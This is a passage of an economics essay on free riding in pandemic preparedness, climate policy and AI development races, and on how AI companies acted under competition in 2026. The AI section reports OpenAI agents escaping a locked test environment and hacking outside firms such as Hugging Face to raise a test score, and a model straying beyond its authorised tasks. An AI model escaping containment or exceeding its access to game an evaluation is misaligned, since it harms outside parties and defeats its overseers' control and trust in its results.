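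A separate argument for the biological measures is based on the cost of pandemics like Covid-19. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing their probability from 1 per cent a year to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This argument still depends on a judgement that the measures would reduce the risk by a fifth, but it doesn't require estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

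The result also depends on Ord's risk estimates. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the programme removed the same fraction of it, the programme would be worth about $65 billion on the cautious assumptions and would fail the cost-benefit test. It would still pass on the assumptions in the last row of the table, where it would be worth about $800 billion.

### Ord's reply

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can't base policy on the view that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. This view would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject it.

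Ord replied that concern for the future doesn't have to go that far. Many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad, for example because it would break a partnership between generations that goes back thousands of years. People who hold such views can still believe in limits to the sacrifices a government may demand. Ord's own proposals are modest. He estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth of a per cent of its income on reducing existential risk, and suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1 per cent.

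Thornley answered that a government can't use these arguments to decide how much risk reduction to require for each billion dollars it spends. This is a problem for anyone writing a budget, but it doesn't follow that the future should count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley want governments to pay for refuges that would help civilisation recover, as long as people alive today are willing to fund them. Ord's concern for the future lowers the optimal level of risk and so widens the gap, but if Shulman and Thornley are right, there is a gap even without it.

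### Which part of the shortfall is international

Free riding between countries is a poor explanation for the US government's failure to fund the programme if Americans would gain from it even after paying for all of it. The exception is if the government expects someone else to pay, as in the game of Chicken. On the cautious figures, the United States gains $246 billion by paying for the programme itself and $646 billion if others pay. It would do better to wait only if it thought the chance of others paying was above 38 per cent, which is hard to believe for a programme built mostly around American defences.

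The more likely causes are therefore domestic. Voters may not reward prevention, or officials may think the danger is much smaller than Ord does. If those officials are right, which the calculation can't determine, there may be no shortfall.

Shulman and Thornley also describe a case in which free riding between countries would matter. Suppose a programme cost $1 trillion and again cut the risk by 0.1 points. It would be worth only $646 billion to Americans, so they should not buy it alone. But it would also protect nearly 8 billion other people. If they valued it at more than $354 billion in total, a coalition of countries could gain by sharing the cost. That requires a value of a statistical life of only about $160,000 outside the United States, so the coalition should probably buy it.

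This programme is hypothetical, so the example shows how to recognise an international shortfall but doesn't measure the real one. The dividing line also depends on the assumptions. At $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the same cut in risk would be worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans, so they should pay the whole $1 trillion themselves.

### Vaccine factories before the next pandemic

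Pandemics have happened often enough for researchers to rely less on judgment. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate how severe they tend to be, and the last two decades of those records to estimate how often they start. It puts the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 at about 1 per cent a year, and the average global loss from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year.

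They compare waiting for the next pandemic and then building vaccine factories as fast as possible with building the factories beforehand, for $60 billion plus $5 billion a year in upkeep. Building early would let the world vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited. After discounting, this costs only about $35 billion more than waiting, because the factories can make other vaccines between pandemics and governments avoid the high price of building in a hurry. The additional benefit is $539 billion, for a net gain of $504 billion.

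Changing any one of the main assumptions within a plausible range never brings the gain below $288 billion. Pandemics would have to be a twentieth as likely as assumed for building early to become the worse policy. The estimate also excludes pandemics deadlier than the 1918 flu, and including them would raise the gain to nearly $1.3 trillion. It assumes that some vaccine will probably work and that manufacturers can switch many of the factories from a failed vaccine to a successful one. Even so, it is much better evidence for the size of a shortfall than the 0.1-point figure, although it covers only one kind of protection.

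Glennerster and colleagues also give some evidence about the cause. If no other country built vaccine capacity early, the United States would gain $61 billion by doing so alone, or $183 per person, and Brazil would gain $15 billion, or $70 per person. An American programme sized in proportion to population would cost only about $2.5 billion up front. They conclude that every country doing nothing can't be an equilibrium. Yet they reported in 2023 that owners were converting mRNA vaccine factories to other uses.

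Free riding can still reduce the total vaccine capacity that countries build. A country with its own factories competes less for scarce vaccines during a pandemic, which lowers the price for other countries and gives them less reason to build factories themselves. Each country might then hope that others will build first.

Vaccine companies won't fill the gap, because they can't charge for most of the benefit. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that adding capacity for 1.5 billion courses a year would have been worth $1.3 trillion during Covid-19 if it had been ready three months earlier, far more than the companies earned from their vaccines. A later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, also concludes that manufacturers often have too little incentive to expand capacity and work quickly.

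Public spending on pandemic preparedness since Covid-19 has been far below what official panels asked for. In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20 called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, had awarded about $885 million in total by late 2024. In the United States, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years, but Congress did not approve it. The administration started a $5 billion programme for better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments in 2023. But in August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

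The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, though many vaccine researchers disagreed. The stated reason was a belief about the technology, not a hope that other countries would pay for it.

### National and global values of carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is the best-measured case of harm that crosses borders. The social cost of carbon is the harm one more tonne of emissions does to the whole world, and the domestic cost is the part that falls on a single country. A country acting alone would cut emissions only while avoiding another tonne cost less than its domestic cost, so the ratio of the social cost to the domestic cost plays the same role as *n* in the ten-country example.

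Ricke, Drouet and colleagues (2018), in *Country-level social cost of carbon*, put the global harm at $417 per tonne, with a 66 per cent confidence interval from $177 to $805. An earlier version, *Deep uncertainty and broad heterogeneity in country-level social cost of carbon*, reports domestic costs from −$11 to $86. India had the highest, followed by the United States at about $48. A negative cost means that a country would gain from warming, as some cold countries might.

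On these figures, even India would ignore about four fifths of the harm from its emissions if it considered only its own losses, and the United States almost nine tenths. Ricke and colleagues found that the ranking of countries was much more stable than the dollar amounts, which other economists think are too high because of the climate damage model used. Ricke and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of cutting emissions, so their figures measure how much harm each country has reason to ignore, but not how many worthwhile cuts it fails to make.

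Free riding may not be the only problem. UC San Diego's *New Research Forecasts U.S. Among Top Nations to Suffer Economic Damage* reports the researchers' view that many countries have not yet recognised how much they stand to lose.

US agencies have formally used a social cost of carbon to judge regulations since 2010, according to the slides *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Lazarus, 2024). The government has used both global and domestic values for this cost.

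| Administration | Value per tonne | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | About $1 to $7 | Americans' |
| Biden, from 2021 | $51 | Everyone's |
| Biden, Environmental Protection Agency from 2023 | $190 | Everyone's |
| Trump, second term | None in most decisions | Nobody's |

The $7 and $51 figures both use a 3 per cent discount rate, and they differ mainly because the $7 figure leaves out harm to foreigners. The roughly sevenfold gap is therefore a rough official measure of the incentive to free ride. Most of the increase from $51 to $190 came from a lower discount rate and newer estimates of the damage.

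In 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that had set the common value, and his budget office told agencies to leave climate damage out of their calculations unless a law required it. The administration said the estimates had a poor scientific basis. Leaving the damage out values it at zero. If warming harms Americans, free riding can't justify that value, because a free rider would still count harm to its own people.

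### When a large country gains by cutting alone

The usual estimates imply that most cuts are worthwhile only if countries share the benefits. But Bilal and Känzig (2025) argue in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* that climate damage is so large that the United States and the European Union would each gain from deep cuts even if no other country made any.

Most earlier studies compare countries that had unusually warm years with countries that did not, which cancels out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, instead follow the world economy after years in which the whole planet was unusually warm, for instance because of El Niño. They find much larger losses and attribute them to the droughts, storms and heatwaves that come with a warmer planet, especially warmer oceans.

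The table shows how this changes what each economy should do alone. Cutting emissions by about 23 per cent costs nothing, so it would be worthwhile even if climate change did no damage.

| | Conventional damage | Bilal and Känzig's damage |
|---|---|---|
| US domestic cost per tonne | $22 | $226 |
| Share of the US economy worth decarbonising alone | 30% | 86% |
| EU domestic cost per tonne | $28 | $216 |
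| Share of the EU economy worth decarbonising alone | 32% | 84% |

(Bilal and Känzig calculate the shares from somewhat lower costs per tonne, because they spread the cuts over the years to 2050. They also apply American estimates of the cost of cutting emissions to Europe.)

Larger damage doesn't remove the externality. The global harm in their work is still about six times the American share, much the same ratio as in conventional estimates. But with larger damage, more emissions cuts pay for themselves at home. They report that American climate policies cost about $80 per tonne on average. If a tonne of emissions costs the United States $22, such policies are worthwhile only when Americans count the benefit to foreigners, so free riding explains why the country does too little. If it costs the country $226, the policies pay for themselves at home, and the explanation has to be domestic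 politics or a mistake about the damage.

The European Union makes power stations and heavy industry buy permits for their emissions. These permits cost roughly €60 to €80 per tonne for most of 2024 and 2025. That is well above the conventional estimate of Europe's own losses from each tonne emitted, so on that estimate Europe does more in these industries than a free rider would. Bilal and Känzig's estimate of those losses is higher than the permit price, which implies that Europe would benefit from a higher price even if it considered only its own losses.

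### The dispute over climate damage

Bilal and Känzig have revised their estimates several times. Lazarus's slides put their June 2024 estimate of the global harm at $1,056 per tonne. By November, they had raised it to $1,367 and estimated that each degree of warming reduces world GDP by 12 per cent. Their January 2026 revision puts the loss from a permanent one-degree rise above 20 per cent, but lowers the harm per tonne to $1,207. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026, as Owen and Schneider note in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*.

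In the revision, the United States still gains by cutting emissions on its own, but this conclusion is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the global harm runs from $399 to $2,015 per tonne. If Americans bear about a sixth of that harm, as the earlier estimates imply, their domestic cost could range from about $66 to $333 per tonne. The lower figure is below the $80 per tonne that a typical policy costs.

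The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* rejects the result altogether, calling it an extreme outlier and the method bizarre, though it also quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who saw no reason to think the results would not hold up. One reason for doubt is that Bilal and Känzig's figures imply that world GDP per person would now be more than 20 per cent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They answer that the effect in any one year was small enough for ordinary booms and recessions to hide it.

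Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue more broadly that the effect of climate on the economy varies too much between places and over time to be estimated reliably from past data. For example, a country may become less vulnerable as it gets richer, and a few economic disasters or miracles can distort the results. They repeated several prominent studies and found that the answers changed a lot with the researchers' choices. Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, reports that a few unusual observations drove the results of three such studies, including Bilal and Känzig's. Bilal and Känzig say they checked for this and found that no particular year had an outsized effect.

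This criticism weakens low estimates as well as high ones. Curtin and Burgess say they don't deny that carbon emissions harm others, and Garvin Jabusch argues in *ProMarket* that they have shown the limits of the data, not that climate change does little damage. If Curtin and Burgess are right, nobody can say with confidence whether the United States cuts emissions too little because it ignores harm to foreigners or because it neglects its own interests.

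The answer is clearer for small countries. A country that bears 1 per cent of the global harm would lose only about $12 from each tonne it emits, even on Bilal and Känzig's latest estimate. Cuts at $80 per tonne would cost that country more than it gained, although they would be worth about 15 times their cost to the world.

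## What AI developers have done under competition

Several of the race models describe competition between the companies that build the most advanced AI, so what those companies do is some evidence of which models fit. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew a promise to pause, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down alone. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, then both delayed some of their own work without waiting for anyone else.

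### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Under this policy, Anthropic promised to pause if safety procedures could not keep up, regardless of what rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

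Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), whether the company promises to delay a dangerous model depends on its competitors:

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
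| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No delay |

The promise in the top row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves much like this, because the size of its lead limits how cautious it can be. The middle row describes conditional cooperation, as in a stag hunt. The bottom row resembles Tan's model, in which a developer expects its rival to go ahead regardless.

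Anthropic described the change as "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In Polborn's model, too, the most reckless competitor determines the danger for everyone.

This is weaker evidence for the race models than it looks. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise has an obvious reason to blame its competitors, and Anthropic added that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would have troubled a developer with no rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone, although Anthropic had managed by itself, at a reasonable cost,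 to put less demanding ones in place in May 2025.

Uncertainty about thresholds also makes cooperation harder. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a clear threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own doubts about whether a model had crossed one weakened its case. Groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments also failed to cooperate when the threshold was uncertain, though for a different reason.

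Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new terms. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as a commitment the company couldn't back out of. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers stopped believing safety commitments from any AI company. This distrust could make a race worse, because a promise of caution slows rivals only if they believe it.

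Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). But that freedom gives little reassurance to a rival deciding how fast to develop AI.

### Requests to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a test. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By late September it had more than 1,300.

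The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Their letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

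The letter is what one would expect from people who understand a danger but feel unable to reduce it alone. However, signing committed them to little, because they were asking for the means to slow down at some later date. An employee who would oppose any particular slowdown could still have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

Anthropic's chief executive was more definite in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly controlled agents might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers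 to learn much from them. Bostrom likewise expects safety work to go fastest once a capable system exists.

The only step Amodei offered to take alone was to give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. He proposed slowing AI development through common limits among companies in democratic countries, and later through an agreement with authoritarian governments. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

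Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and said that his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed. A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it to build the next one.

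### Delays that did not wait for rivals

OpenAI had already stopped some work by then. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

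Anthropic's clearest step was to postpone its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei (2026) described the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of several measures Anthropic had taken on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. Smaller research projects continued. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

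Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These delays fit the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh quite well, since a leader in those models may choose some caution even if its rival chooses none. They are hard to explain with a simple prisoner's dilemma or with Tan's assumption about rivals.

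Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete six-week standstill would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese developers. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other research continued.

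### What the companies gained and lost

A company that pauses may be protecting itself. OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's computers, which exposed the company to lawsuits, embarrassment and whatever the agents might do next. A model that strays beyond its instructions is also a worse product. Anthropic spent part of its delay protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them would take much of the company's investment. Even a developer that cared nothing for outsiders would take some of these precautions.

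Safety can also help with hiring. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company which stays in front to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster.

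The most sceptical account, *Same Song, New Ticker* on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic had also listed its shares only eleven days before the essay appeared. The blogger nevertheless believes that the company postponed something, because it had already told investors in its prospectus of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

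The same blog describes an earlier, longer delay, in which Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But the company released new models in September and November, so the later pretraining delay did not interrupt sales.

The company's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the essay, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which obliges some funds to buy.

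Staff moves are another sign of effort. Anthropic transferred dozens of technical employees to safety, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers show a change of direction, but not what share of the company's research goes to safety. Amodei writes that a "substantial fraction" of the company's efforts has always gone to studying and addressing risks, which could mean 10 per cent or 40 per cent.

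### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Amodei's second essay compares what Anthropic does voluntarily with what he wants Congress to require of every frontier company. The comparison roughly indicates what a competitor would choose if one decision bound everyone.

| | Anthropic alone | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a much more capable model may help to improve the next one | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, with possible extensions |
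| Who can stop the training or release of a dangerous model | Anthropic | A public authority |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Yes | Yes |

The wait he proposes for everyone is four to six times as long as the one his company accepts on its own. The race models predict a difference in this direction. They may also explain why the bottom row shows no difference, since letting evaluators in slows a developer only a little.

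But the ratio doesn't measure the risk gap. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait a first step and may lengthen it. A law would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, so Amodei could want the longer wait for commercial reasons. And his proposal doesn't bind him, just as proposals didn't bind Barrett and Dannenberg's players.

Some critics think even the longer wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop rather than slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 12 weeks.

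### What the public says it wants

Polls suggest that many Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 per cent said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. It also cites a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to "destroy humanity" someday. Both figures deserve some caution, because an AI agent found them for the essay, which does not give the sample sizes or the full questions.

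In the same month, campaigners published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In their own polling, 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. The wording makes it easy to agree, because it mentions safety and public consent but not the medical advances that a ban might delay.

None of these polls measures the living people's optimum. Someone who thinks AI is moving too quickly might want a delay of three months or thirty years, might be worried about extinction or about his job, and might change his mind if the slowdown applied only to his own country. The 53 per cent figure measures a belief about what will happen, not how much danger those people would accept in return for longer lives or higher incomes. Two of Jones's planners, with cut-offs of 5 per cent and 29 per cent,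 could give the same answer to every poll question.

A better survey question would state the trade-off. For example, researchers could ask whether people would support a rule that bound every developer in every country, delayed new medicines by two years and cut the chance of disaster from 5 to 3 per cent. Even then, an American sample would leave out most of the people at risk.

The polls suggest that the present pace is faster than people want. Those who find it too fast outnumber those who find it too slow by about thirty to one, which would be odd if most people knowingly accepted the pace for the sake of its benefits.

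### Attempts to change the incentives

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators.

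The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. It could help in a stag hunt if credible auditors gave developers more reason to trust each other, which depends partly on what the auditors can see and publish.

Talks with China have also begun, although neither government welcomed the idea of slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Later in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The channel may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not show either country how fast the other is developing AI, which both would need to know to pace development together.

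American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Because the requirement applies to competing developers too, complying does not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage, and publication lets them compare each other's precautions. The requirement does not make developers pay for the harm they might cause, as the liability proposals aim to do.

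The people who wrote the laws do not seem to think them sufficient. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws urged AI companies to slow down together, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

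### Incumbents and less careful rivals

Many critics suspect that calls for restraint protect the companies that make them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially at the urging of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only large developers can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

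The proposal could be right even if its motive were selfish. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rule that slows everyone can benefit the companies and still reduce the danger. Some of the measures Amodei asks for, such as keeping full liability and allowing stricter state laws, would burden Anthropic. He would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers Le Pogam, though they would face the same rules if they grew large enough.

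The waiting period's effect on competition would depend on which models legislators applied it to. If it applied only to models more capable than any already in use, the leading company would have to wait while others caught up. If it applied whenever a company made a large advance on its own previous model, every company would have to wait and the leader would stay ahead.

Other critics fear that slowing down would let someone worse take the lead. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind forever, so any agreement in a close race would be very unstable. Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify its new policy, and Amodei still opposes halting AI development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

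The strength of the argument depends on how much less careful the rival would be. Suppose a developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it launches now and 8 per cent if it waits, while its rival's system has a 15 per cent chance. Waiting lowers the overall risk if the chance of losing the lead is below about 29 per cent. If the rival's system also had an 8 per cent chance, waiting would be safer even if the developer were sure to lose the lead. Developers are poor judges of this, since each tends to trust its own precautions more than other people's.

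The argument is more serious for a long slowdown. Over Häggström's six generations, legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, more than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American developers usually lead Chinese ones. That is an upper limit on the delay, because other research could continue during each wait. But a law that bound only American companies might use up most of their lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Amodei therefore wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the two governments talk.
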